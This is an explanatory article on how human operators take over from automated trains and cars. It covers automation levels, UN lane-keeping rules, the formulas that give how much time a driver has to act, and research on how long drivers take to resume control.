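# Human takeover from automated trains and vehicles: whether operators can intervene in time

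## What is a handover, and which trains and vehicles depend on one?

Many trains and cars drive themselves for part of a journey and rely on a person for the rest. That person may sit behind a steering wheel, in a train cab or in a control centre, and has to act when the automation reaches its limits or breaks down.

In one such case, on 1 September 2018, a Jubilee line train on the London Underground was driving itself when it stopped at Finchley Road station and only some of its doors opened. The operator in the cab pressed the door buttons repeatedly without effect, while a tone signalled that departure was ten seconds away. He opened the cab door, looked along the train, and threw a switch that bypasses the door interlock, the circuit that keeps a train from leaving with its doors open. Then he pressed the start buttons. The train drove itself to West Hampstead in 56 seconds, reaching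 62 km/h, with ten doorways open and about 30 people on board, none of whom fell out. *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the incident.

In a handover, the automation releases control to a person. In a takeover, the person resumes control, whether or not the automation asked for it. Either can happen without the other. For example, a car can release control to a driver who never takes it, or a driver can take control from a system that would have kept driving without trouble. At Finchley Road the automation drove the train throughout. When the operator threw the switch, he took over the check that the doors had closed, and that type of train had no audible warning to remind him that he alone was now responsible for it.

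### Road levels and railway grades

The scale for road vehicles runs from 0 to 5. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a joint standard of the engineering association SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization. The standard divides the driving task into steering, speed control, and detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but handles only part of the detection, so the driver must supervise throughout. A Level 3 system performs the whole task within set conditions, and its driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures within those conditions, so it needs no driver as a fallback. A Level 5 system does the same but is not limited to set conditions.

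Railways have their own scale, the Grade of Automation (GoA). Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, sets out four grades. The table lists them beside the three road levels that matter most for takeovers.

| | Who controls the motion | Who watches the road or track | Who must act when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Automation | Driver, all the time | Driver, with or without warning |
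| Level 3 car | Automation | Automation | Automation in an emergency, otherwise the driver on request |
| Level 4 car | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| GoA1 train | Driver, under automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 train | Automation, once the driver has started it | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 train | Automation | Automation | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 train | Automation | Automation | Automation, or staff who are not on the train |

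Railway grades and vehicle levels correspond only partly. GoA2 resembles Level 2, since in both a machine moves the vehicle and a person keeps watch. No railway grade matches Level 3, in which the driver sits at the controls but is free to read a book until alerted to take over. GoA3 comes nearest, but its attendant may be several cars away from the cab.

Both scales describe roles, and a person keeps a role even while neglecting it. For example, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the previous edition, says that someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. A level therefore specifies who is supposed to act, but not whether that person can. Carmakers have blurred the roles further with the label "Level 2+". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard,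 rejected the label in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She said there are no in-betweens, because the driver either has to keep watching or does not.

### What automatic protection already takes off the driver

Automatic train operation accelerates the train, drives it and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection is a separate system that compares the train's movement with the maximum speed and the point it may not pass, both set by the signalling, and applies the brakes if the train is too fast or about to run too far. At GoA1 the protection system supervises a human driver, and at GoA2 it supervises automatic train operation.

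So even a train driver who drives by hand is no longer the only safeguard against a collision after a missed signal. A GoA2 driver mostly handles what the protection system cannot detect. On the Jubilee line, the operator opens and closes the doors, checks the platform cameras for people or objects caught in the doors, starts the train, monitors the automatic system and watches for obstructions on the track. A Level 2 driver has to do more, catching excessive speed or a shrinking gap as well as obstacles. Cars do have emergency braking, but SAE leaves it out of its automation levels because it steps in only for a moment.

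Protection also depends on correct information about where trains are. In June 2009 a fatal collision on the Washington metro followed the failure of a track circuit, an electrical circuit in the rails that the signalling uses to detect trains. Railway Gazette's *Rail automation news* reported that the metro then switched off automatic train operation and did not resume it until December 2024.

Some critics argue instead that protection systems have too much authority. Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, describe a 2019 derailment on the Bucharest metro. Romanian investigators traced it to software, which caused the protection system to wrongly take control of the train's speed in icy weather. Hunter and McDermid conclude that a manual override of the protection system must be possible. Perhaps, but an override is useful only to someone who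 understands the fault. The switch at Finchley Road overrode the door interlock and let the train leave with its doors open.

### Four kinds of handover

The word "handover" covers situations that ask very different things of a person.

In a requested takeover, the automation signals that the person must resume control and keeps driving in the meantime. The most detailed rules for this are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, a kind of Level 3 feature for motorways. Under these rules, a car must issue a request ahead of a planned event, such as its motorway exit. It must also issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, or a failure that keeps it from meeting the rules. The driver can also trigger a request by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more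 than a second, or showing no sign for some time of being available to drive.

In a silent failure, the person gets no signal and has to notice the problem. Sometimes a part has broken without the system detecting it. More often, probably, nothing has broken and the vehicle has met something its designers did not equip it to handle. Wendling's example was Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, which does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. Its driver therefore has to be ready to take over without notice if another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead. The United Nations rules require the cars they cover to detect a falling load and respond, but in a Level 2 car the driver may have to spot it.

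A drop to manual working is a different kind of handover, in which the automation becomes unavailable for one train or a whole line and everyone concerned knows it. Washington is an extreme example, where drivers operated trains manually for fifteen years. A train can usually stay stopped while its driver works out what to do, so reaction time matters less than whether the driver still knows how to drive manually. Drivers can still come under time pressure, as one did from the departure tone at Finchley Road.

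Control, or part of it, can also pass to someone at a distance. SAE International's interview describes a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing the centre line into oncoming traffic. In remote driving, a person in an operations centre steers and brakes the vehicle past the obstacle over a wireless link. In remote assistance, the person sends instructions or a confirmation and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. According to Wendling, a vehicle that needs a remote driver is Level 3 because it still depends on a human fallback, whereas one that needs only remote assistance is Level 4. On railways, Europe's Rail tested remote driving on a Czech branch line, where the train went over an unprotected level crossing and reacted to an obstacle. A separate Europe's Rail project has tested remote operation in Sweden and Norway as a fallback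 for GoA3 and GoA4.

Level 3 cars depend on the driver taking over when the car requests it. Wendling reasoned that a car cannot sensibly hand control to a person when safety depends on the next moment, and she noted that Germany had already put this principle into law. The car has to manage every urgent situation itself and only then turn to the driver. United Nations rules likewise require the car to brake when a collision is imminent, with full force if necessary, without waiting for the driver. A Level 3 driver should therefore be asked to take over only for problems that can wait a little, and with notice.

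For Level 2 cars and GoA2 trains it is nearly the reverse. The driver has to handle the urgent problems, often without warning, and can catch them only by watching through long uneventful hours. Such watching can leave drivers with too little to do to stay alert, or no longer following what the system is doing. There are exceptions. Level 2 cars do give warnings, protection will stop a GoA2 train for some faults without the driver's help, and a Level 3 car can have a failure too severe to wait for the driver's response. But improving the takeover request does little for a Level 2 driver or a train driver, because their most urgent problems come without one.

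### What is in service in 2026

Most vehicles that depend on a takeover today depend on the unannounced kind. S&P Global expects hands-free Level 2 systems to become the mainstream form of automation between 2026 and 2030, while Level 3 cars remain a niche that BMW and Mercedes-Benz are already pulling back from. Level 4 vehicles operate as driverless taxis in some American and Chinese cities. On the railways, GoA4 lines totalled 1,686 km worldwide in 2023 and made up only 9% of all metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*. Railway Gazette reports that driverless trains also run on the mining company Rio Tinto's 1,700 km freight network in Australia. Outside the metros, Europe's Rail counts only a few projects that have reached GoA2 and has taken the higher grades only as far as demonstration trains.

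### One takeover on a timeline

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving along a motorway while its driver watches a film. The car is inside its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed the system for. For a lane keeping system under the United Nations rules, that means a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions and a speed of no more than 130 km/h. The car is approaching roadworks that the system cannot handle.

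The car issues a takeover request, and the clock starts. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches the limit of what the automation can handle, here the start of the roadworks. The driver looks up, finds the wheel, works out what is going on, and steers or brakes. The takeover time is the time from the request to that first deliberate input. What remains is the takeover buffer:

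takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

If the time budget is 10 seconds and the driver's first input comes after 4, the buffer is 6 seconds, and the driver has to complete the whole manoeuvre in that time. If the first input comes after 11 seconds, the buffer is negative, and the car reaches the roadworks with nobody in control unless it acts on its own.

These terms follow Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on takeovers. They found that researchers use the words inconsistently, especially for the moment when a takeover time ends. Some researchers end it when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Liang and colleagues end it at the first conscious input, which studies usually detect as a steering angle beyond 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Their choice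 makes sense because the time people need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes from one situation to another, so it indicates little about how hard the takeover was. However, the first conscious input only begins a manoeuvre, and the driver may not yet have looked in the mirror.

If the driver gives no input, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safer state, usually through a controlled stop. Under the United Nations rules, the car begins its request with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off any film on its own screens. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and add a vibration or similar physical cue. It keeps driving during these warnings. From 10 seconds after the request begins, and normally no earlier, it may start the manoeuvre, slowing at a rate that should not exceed 4 m/s² until it stops, in its own lane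 if necessary.

The car therefore waits at least ten seconds before it acts, but the time budget can be longer or shorter than that. For a planned event, the car must issue the request early enough to wait ten seconds and still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds to stop at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 19 seconds before the event. For an unplanned event, the car issues the request when it detects the event, and the time budget depends on the sensors' range and the car's speed.

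A silent failure comes with no takeover request, so this timeline has no starting point. Researchers and investigators have to choose another, such as the moment the automation went wrong or the moment an attentive person could first have seen the hazard. The equivalent of a time budget then depends on how far ahead the person can see and how fast the vehicle is travelling.

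## How much time does speed leave for a person to act?

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v towards something that blocks its path, and the automation detects the obstacle at distance S. The person will stop the vehicle by braking at a constant rate a. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2a, so the person has to start braking before the vehicle enters that last stretch. The vehicle can cover the rest, S − v²/2a, at full speed while the person is still reacting. Dividing that distance by v gives a time:

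T = (S − v²/2a)/v − τ

The last term, τ, is the time the system takes to recognise the obstacle before it warns anyone. T is therefore the longest takeover time that still lets a person stop short of the obstacle. If T is negative, even a person who reacted instantly would hit it.

The time left for a person to act, T = S/v − v/2a − τ, falls as speed rises because the vehicle reaches the obstacle sooner (S/v) and needs more time set aside for braking (v/2a). T is shorter than the time budget, which runs until the vehicle would reach the obstacle and equals S/v − τ at a steady speed. The difference, v/2a, is the smallest takeover buffer in which a driver can still stop. In a silent failure, S is the distance at which the person could first see the hazard, and T must also cover the time taken to notice it.

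### A car on a motorway

If a car detects a stationary obstacle 250 m ahead and warns its driver at once, τ is zero. If the driver then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the maximum that United Nations rules allow for a minimal risk manoeuvre, T is 12.9 seconds at 60 km/h, 6.2 seconds at 95 km/h and 2.4 seconds at 130 km/h. Going from 60 to 130 km/h slightly more than doubles the speed but cuts T by about four-fifths. At 161 km/h, T is zero. At 130 km/h, a driver who first brakes 4 seconds after the request, 1.6 seconds too late, still hits the obstacle at 77 km/h.

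The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 250 m, braking at 4 m/s² | 12.9 s | 6.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 14.0 s | 7.8 s | 4.7 s |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 10.8 s | 2.9 s | −2.1 s |
| Detection at 200 m | 9.9 s | 4.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Detection at 400 m | 21.9 s | 11.9 s | 6.6 s |
| Changing lane instead of braking | 13.1 s | 7.6 s | 5.1 s |

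Braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road, nearly doubles the time a person has to act at 130 km/h but adds little at 60 km/h. A slippery road, where the car manages perhaps 2 m/s², takes away more time than hard braking adds.

The distance needed to steer around an obstacle grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. To change lane, the car has to move about 3.5 m sideways. If it accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² for half the manoeuvre and then decelerates sideways at the same rate, that takes 1.9 seconds at any speed. At 130 km/h the car covers 68 m in that time, but needs 163 m to stop. Below about 54 km/h, braking takes less distance. These figures are idealised. A swerve of 4 m/s² is violent for someone who was reading a moment earlier, and the driver has to check that the other lane is empty.

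The advantage of steering is even greater for driverless race cars. According to *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022), they need to detect an obstacle about 100 m away to steer round it, and this distance hardly grows above 200 km/h. It probably levels off because aerodynamic downforce presses race cars harder onto the track as they speed up. Ordinary cars get little downforce. The same paper illustrates the effect of τ with a car at 300 km/h, which travels about 17 m during 200 milliseconds of processing.

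A sensor range of 250 m is a best case. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025), a paper about warning drivers off unsafe overtaking, gives ranges of up to 200 m for radar and lidar (which maps the surroundings with laser light) and up to 250 m for cameras. A bend, a hill or a lorry in front can cut the range to much less. *Towards mmWave V2X in 5G and Beyond to Support Automated Driving* (2020) adds that objects hidden behind other vehicles limit how fast an automated car can safely go.

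Road engineers allow longer distances for human drivers. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports that American design guidance recommends 200 to 400 m at 100 km/h for a driver to perceive an unusual situation and react, depending on the road and the manoeuvre. A car covers that distance in 7 to 14 seconds, while a camera with a 250 m range gives 9 seconds. The guidance covers complicated cases such as the approach to a toll plaza, so it represents the upper end of what a driver needs. But it assumes that the person is already driving, not taking over from an automated system.

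The formula can also give the highest speed at which a car leaves a given T. A lane keeping system under the United Nations rules normally waits ten seconds before it starts to stop the car itself. For T to be ten seconds with detection at 250 m and braking at 4 m/s², the car can go no faster than 72 km/h. With detection at 200 m, the limit is about 60 km/h. Keeping the ten seconds at 130 km/h would take 524 m of warning, about twice the reach of the best camera. A map can supply that warning for a motorway exit or known roadworks, but not for a load that has just fallen off a truck.

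Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, tested 83 mostly young drivers in a simulator. In one scenario, their car, travelling at 130 km/h, approached a stationary vehicle in its lane. One group always had 7 seconds to take over, or 253 m at that speed, which is almost exactly a camera's range. The other two groups had 6 seconds if it was their first takeover and 4 seconds if it was a later one.

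At 130 km/h a car travels 144 m in four seconds but needs 163 m to stop at 4 m/s², so a driver in the four-second condition who braked at that rate would have hit the vehicle even with an instant reaction. Tanshi and Söffker had set the time budgets by adding one or two seconds for the manoeuvre to the takeover times they had measured earlier, and stopping from 130 km/h within a two-second buffer would take about 9 m/s². Their drivers had to brake at the limit or change lane while another car approached from behind in the next one. They concluded that 7 seconds suited two of their three scenarios. In their preceding study, the time drivers needed depended more on speed than on the number of other road users or the presence of a junction. If that holds generally, drivers at higher speeds need more time to take over but have less of it.

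### A train at 300 km/h

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. Under the European Union's rolling-stock rules (EUR-Lex, 2025), designers may generally count on a braking force through the wheels of no more than about 15% of the train's weight, falling to 10% at 350 km/h. These limits correspond to decelerations of about 1.5 and 1 m/s². Braking at a constant 1 m/s², a train needs 3,472 m to stop from 300 km/h, which is close to the 3,650 m maximum the rules allow with the brakes intact.

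If an obstacle is on the track 800 m ahead and the driver brakes the instant it comes into view, the train still reaches it at about 263 km/h. T is minus 32 seconds, so the driver would have had to start braking about half a minute before the obstacle was visible. Real brakes do worse because they take time to build up. The rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008), since replaced, assumed three seconds for this and then required at least 0.9 m/s² between 300 and 230 km/h with some equipment out of action. On those figures, the train reaches the obstacle at 278 km/h. The rules also allowed 4,690 m for a stop from 300 km/h on slippery rails with further faults. Ordinary braking is gentler, and at the minimum rates in the same document, a stop from 300 km/h takes roughly 7.7 km.

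Drivers often detect obstacles from much less than 800 m away. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published measurements of how far ahead train drivers detect things. In German field experiments, the median was 400 m for a person in a safety jacket, 300 m for a car and 240 m for a person in ordinary clothes. At night, all of these fell below 60 m. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within 300 m only from 88 km/h or less, and within 60 m only from 39 km/h or less. In Japanese accident records, the median detection distance was 60 m for fallen trees and 30 m for fallen rocks. These records probably overstate the problem, because they leave out obstacles that drivers spotted early enough to avoid an accident.

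Tagiew and Balaji also cite an analysis of accident data from one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and about 12% across all conditions. The 28% estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%. Still, drivers watching the track prevent only a minority of collisions with obstacles on an ordinary line, and can prevent almost none at high speed.

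### Signals inside the cab

Fast trains can run because their drivers don't have to see what they are stopping for. On a conventional line, the driver starts braking at a trackside warning signal, before reaching the stop signal. At 300 km/h (83 m per second), the driver could easily misread or miss the warning signal, which would have to stand several kilometres before the stop signal. Cab signalling shows the information on the driver's display instead. On French high-speed trains, according to SNCF's *La signalisation aux abords des voies*, an antenna under the train picks up electric signals from the track, and the display shows the current speed and the speed limit.

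The European Train Control System (ETCS), the European standard for cab signalling and train protection, calculates the braking point for each train. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the example of a train at 300 km/h on a slight downhill. The first indication appears on the display 7,513 m before the stopping point. The driver then has nine seconds to begin braking before the permitted speed starts to fall. If the driver does nothing, ETCS gives further warnings and applies the emergency brake four seconds after the nine seconds end. The train travels 1,083 m in these 13 seconds. The remaining distance accounts for brake build-up, braking, the slope, and margins for wet rails and for error in the measured speed.

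A carmaker starts from what the sensors can see, and the driver gets whatever time is left. Railway engineers use the formula in reverse, fixing the driver's time first and then calculating how far ahead the warning must come. They can do this because the signalling system tracks other trains far beyond anyone's view. The method also adapts to poor brakes. In another of the agency's examples, the driver of a freight train with slow-acting brakes at 100 km/h gets nearly 20 seconds before the permitted speed falls. With lineside signals, the braking point is the same for every train, so a train with weaker brakes has to run slower.

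Cab signalling does not protect a train from obstacles that the signalling cannot detect. In an example from SNCF, a high-speed train hits an animal on the track, the driver stops for safety checks, and the system slows and stops the trains behind. The first driver gets no warning of the animal. Automatic train operation does not solve this problem either. According to ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, it does not command the emergency brake under ETCS.

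A metro train braking at 1 m/s² from 80 km/h stops in 247 m, about a fourteenth of the distance a train needs from 300 km/h. If the driver can see an obstacle at 300 m, T is 2.4 seconds, the same as for the car at 130 km/h. In a curved tunnel, or when someone falls from a platform as the train enters the station, the driver sees the obstacle too late and T is negative again. Metros that run without drivers therefore rely on physical barriers to keep people and objects off the track.

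### Running closer together

Automation can cut the time a person has to act by driving faster or by shortening headways, the gaps between one vehicle and the next. Operators want shorter headways because track is expensive. In the 300 km/h example, a train takes 90 seconds to cover the 7,513 m warning distance alone, and the length of the signalling block and equipment delays add more time.

Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026), in *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment*, simulated how much capacity automatic train operation could add on a busy Dutch corridor around Amsterdam. Most of their changes cut slack that planners allow for human drivers. For GoA2, they reduced the headway allowance for intercity trains from 60 to 45 seconds and the driver's reaction time, when the signalling clears more track ahead, from 2 seconds to 0. They also raised the ordinary braking rate from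 0.5 to 0.72 m/s². For GoA4, which has no driver, they halved the last four seconds that ETCS allows before the emergency brake. The share of line capacity in use fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, enough for an extra train per hour. The inputs come from expert judgement and some Dutch trials, so the result depends heavily on the planners' assumptions.

Later braking leaves a supervising driver less time to step in. From 130 km/h, braking at 0.5 m/s² starts 1,304 m before the stopping point, while braking at 0.72 m/s² starts 906 m before it. An emergency stop at 1 m/s² takes 652 m. If the automation fails to brake, a driver who is watching for it has 18 seconds to notice and react when the planned rate is 0.5 m/s², and 7 seconds when it is 0.72 m/s². On a protected line, ETCS would intervene if the train were heading for a stop signal, but not necessarily if it were about to run past a platform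 with a clear line beyond.

Moving block signalling reduces headways without shortening the driver's warning. Conventional signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and admits one train to each, so a following train must wait until the one ahead has cleared a whole block. Moving block continuously tracks the rear of the train ahead, so the following train can close up to its own braking distance plus a margin.

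Virtual coupling goes further, and so do truck platoons, in which several trucks follow one another closely with their brakes linked by radio. Both rely on the vehicle in front needing distance to stop too. If the leader brakes at the same rate as the follower, the follower can use the gap g between them plus the leader's own braking distance, v²/2a. That makes S equal to g + v²/2a, the braking terms cancel, and the formula reduces to

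T = g/v − τ

When two trucks travel at 80 km/h with 15 m between them and can brake equally hard, the second must start braking less than 0.7 seconds after the first to avoid a collision. If the first can brake at 6 m/s² and the second only at 5 m/s², that time drops to 0.3 seconds. No driver can serve as a backup at that gap, however well trained, so the radio link and the automatic brakes have to work. If the link fails, the system must widen the gap itself, because a person would learn of the failure too late.

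Trains can leave more time to act. At 300 km/h, a train following 1 km behind another has 12 seconds to react, provided the leader slows down normally, so that the two trains' braking distances cancel out. If the leader derails or hits something and stops abruptly, the follower needs its full 3.5 km braking distance but has only 1 km.

### When the system copes until it can't

The operator can also lose time without any change in speed or spacing. S in the formula is the distance at which the system detects the hazard, but the system may not alert anyone at that point. It may keep correcting, or wait to be sure. If the car in the motorway example detects the obstacle at 250 m but tries to deal with it alone until 100 m, the driver's T at 130 km/h falls from 2.4 seconds to minus 1.7. The driver sees no sign of trouble until the car hands over control.

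ETCS avoids this with its staged warnings. Staged warnings are harder to provide on a road because a car identifies hazards less reliably. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* gives the example of a flying pass, in which a faster car comes up behind another and overtakes without slowing. An automated car could mistake this for danger, and such false alarms may make drivers less vigilant over time. But if the system checks for two seconds before warning, τ is 2 seconds, which leaves the driver 0.4 seconds at 130 km/h.

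### Ways automation adds time

Automation can lengthen S by using sensors outside the vehicle. *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving* (2019) proposes attaching sensors to the guide posts along a motorway, so that cars receive warnings from beyond the range of their own sensors. Its simulations test whether such a network would detect traffic completely enough to guide vehicles, and false detections are one difficulty. Cars can also share sensor data, which helps them detect objects hidden behind a lorry. At 130 km/h, every extra 36 m of warning gives the driver another second.

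Automatic braking helps more, and immediately. If the car at 130 km/h starts slowing at a gentle 2 m/s² the moment it issues the request, instead of holding its speed, the driver can wait 5.7 seconds rather than 2.4 before braking at 4 m/s². If the car itself brakes at 4 m/s² from the start, it stops with 87 m to spare without the driver's help. But a car that slows for every doubtful object becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it.

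More time does not always produce a better takeover. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U across the studies they reviewed, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds the time a driver is likely to need to take over, then worsen when the budget is unnecessarily long. They propose that a car predict the takeover time for its driver and situation and add a buffer. Tanshi and Söffker saw something similar in an earlier experiment, where drivers at 70 to 80 km/h had 8 seconds to deal with a stationary car or a motorway exit. The task was easy for the time allowed, and the drivers put off responding.

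## How long do drivers take to resume control of a car?

In the motorway example, a driver at 130 km/h had 2.4 seconds to start braking, or 5.1 seconds to start changing lane. The average takeover time in experiments is between two and three seconds, which suggests that taking over in time is possible but tight. However, most of those experiments took place in simulators, with drivers who knew that a request would come. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

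### From the request to the first input

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when the car sounds its request to take over. She has to hear and understand it, stop reading, put the phone down, look at the road, and move her hands to the wheel and her foot to the brake. She also has to work out what is wrong, how fast the car is approaching it and whether the next lane is free, and then choose between braking and steering. Her takeover time ends with her first deliberate input. After that, she watches how the car responds and corrects it.

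These steps overlap. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, describe physical, visual and mental steps that start together, any of which can take the longest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide what to do before she has put down her food. Speeding up one step helps only if the driver would otherwise be waiting for it, so a louder alarm does little for someone whose hands are full.

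A driver can take hold of the wheel again well before she understands the scene. Liang and colleagues describe reaching for the wheel as largely a reflex. How long understanding takes depends heavily on the traffic, because the driver has to look at the road and the mirrors in turn and watch another car for a moment to judge its speed. So a sensor that detects her hands on the wheel shows that she is able to steer, but she may not yet understand the traffic around her.

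Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite an experiment of their own that seems to contradict this. Moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request to take over, especially when the arms had far to go. But processing a request is much less work than understanding the traffic, since a driver can know that she must take over without knowing why.

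In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) assessed speed and quality separately as 57 drivers took over in a simulator. Drivers who were more aware of the situation, as measured by questionnaires and eye tracking, responded faster, particularly in their reflexive movements. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity (the driver's ability minus what the situation demands), so a quick response is weak evidence of a good takeover.

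### An average of 2.72 seconds

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They included only experiments in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and which measured takeover time from a request or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

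This range is a poor measure of human ability because drivers had very different tasks in the experiments. Near the bottom, drivers who had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. At the top, drivers took 19.8 seconds after the start of a 60-second countdown, when they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to, a distinction taken from older research on braking. Drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they touch the controls.

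Each of the 520 figures that Liang and colleagues describe as takeover cases is an average over a group, and individual times vary more. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) cites earlier work on takeovers without time pressure, in which the averages were between 4.5 and 6 seconds but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

### Why road tests give 1.14 seconds

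Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds for cars on the road, less than half the figure from the 129 studies. They cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

Differences between the drivers probably explain much of the gap. Manufacturers usually employ trained drivers to sit in their test cars and watch the road. These drivers expect the automation to fail, and they aren't reading or watching a film.

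A statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the 520 averages offers a rough check. For a typical urgent experiment, with a Level 3 car, an audible request, and a driver who is looking at something other than the road but holding nothing, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. It predicts 1.62 seconds for a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to be watching the road, and about 1.5 seconds if the visual task is also removed. Practice shortens takeover times further, so simulator results alone suggest that an attentive, experienced driver would take not much more than 1.14 seconds.

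Differences in definition probably explain some of the rest. The averages for the four manufacturers ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and a nearly fourfold difference between trained drivers suggests that the companies, like researchers, did not all end their measurements at the same moment. The pooled average is also below 1.4 seconds, the lowest possible plain average of four figures with those extremes, so the companies with short times must have contributed most of the cases.

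The reported figures are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations. They are still good evidence that an attentive person can respond within about a second, as the driver of a Level 2 car must, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a driver watching a film in a Level 3 car would respond.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues measured each factor's effect in two ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which comes closest to isolating a cause, and they used their model to estimate how the 2.15-second baseline changes when one factor changes. The table gives both results where available.

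| Change | Average difference within experiments | Model estimate (baseline 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 2.71 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | 2.58 s |
| Visual task with free hands, instead of no task | +0.29 s | 1.95 s without the task |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | |
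| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s | |
| Sound instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s | 2.66 s without sound |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s | 1.80 s with vibration added |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and anticipation, and for sound or vibration signals compared with visual ones, each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the rest.

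Urgency has the largest influence on takeover time. Drivers who have more time take longer to respond, but they don't use all of the extra time. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Subtracting these times from the budgets leaves average buffers of about 1.9, 2.0, 3.3 and 4.0 seconds. Drivers with a 3-second budget responded almost two seconds faster than those with a 7-second budget, but still had less than half as long to complete the manoeuvre. The 1.14-second average for simulator drivers with a 3-second budget is the same as the average in the road tests. The exact match is a coincidence, but the result shows that a simulator can produce times that short.

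The meta-analysis *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), which covers 42 papers, found that tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover times, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened them more. For Level 3 cars, Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time in six studies that compared age groups, some with a gap of around fifty years. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but older drivers may take over promptly out of caution, or become less absorbed in their other task. Older drivers can still be slower when nothing is urgent. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. In another,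 with an urgent request on an almost empty road, older drivers averaged 2.41 seconds and younger ones 2.58, but the difference was not significant.

Comparing results across experiments can reverse the apparent effect of a takeover request. Within experiments, drivers took over faster when they received a request. Across all 129 studies, groups that received a request were slower, at 2.75 seconds compared with 2.40 seconds without one, probably because most experiments without requests used Level 2 automation, so their drivers were already watching the road.

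### Designing the request

A visual signal alone is a poor way to ask a driver to take over, because a driver looking at a phone can miss it. Drivers can notice a sound wherever they are looking, and a vibration even while listening to something else. Combining two signals seems to help a little more. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues tested every combination on drivers watching a video. They averaged 2.42 seconds with a visual signal only, 2.23 with sound only, 1.97 with both, and 1.95 with vibration added to both. These differences are small compared with the variation between drivers, which had a standard deviation of about a second.

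In the 2023 obstacle-avoidance study, listeners found the spoken request "Danger, take over" more urgent than "Please take over", and faster speech more urgent than slower speech.

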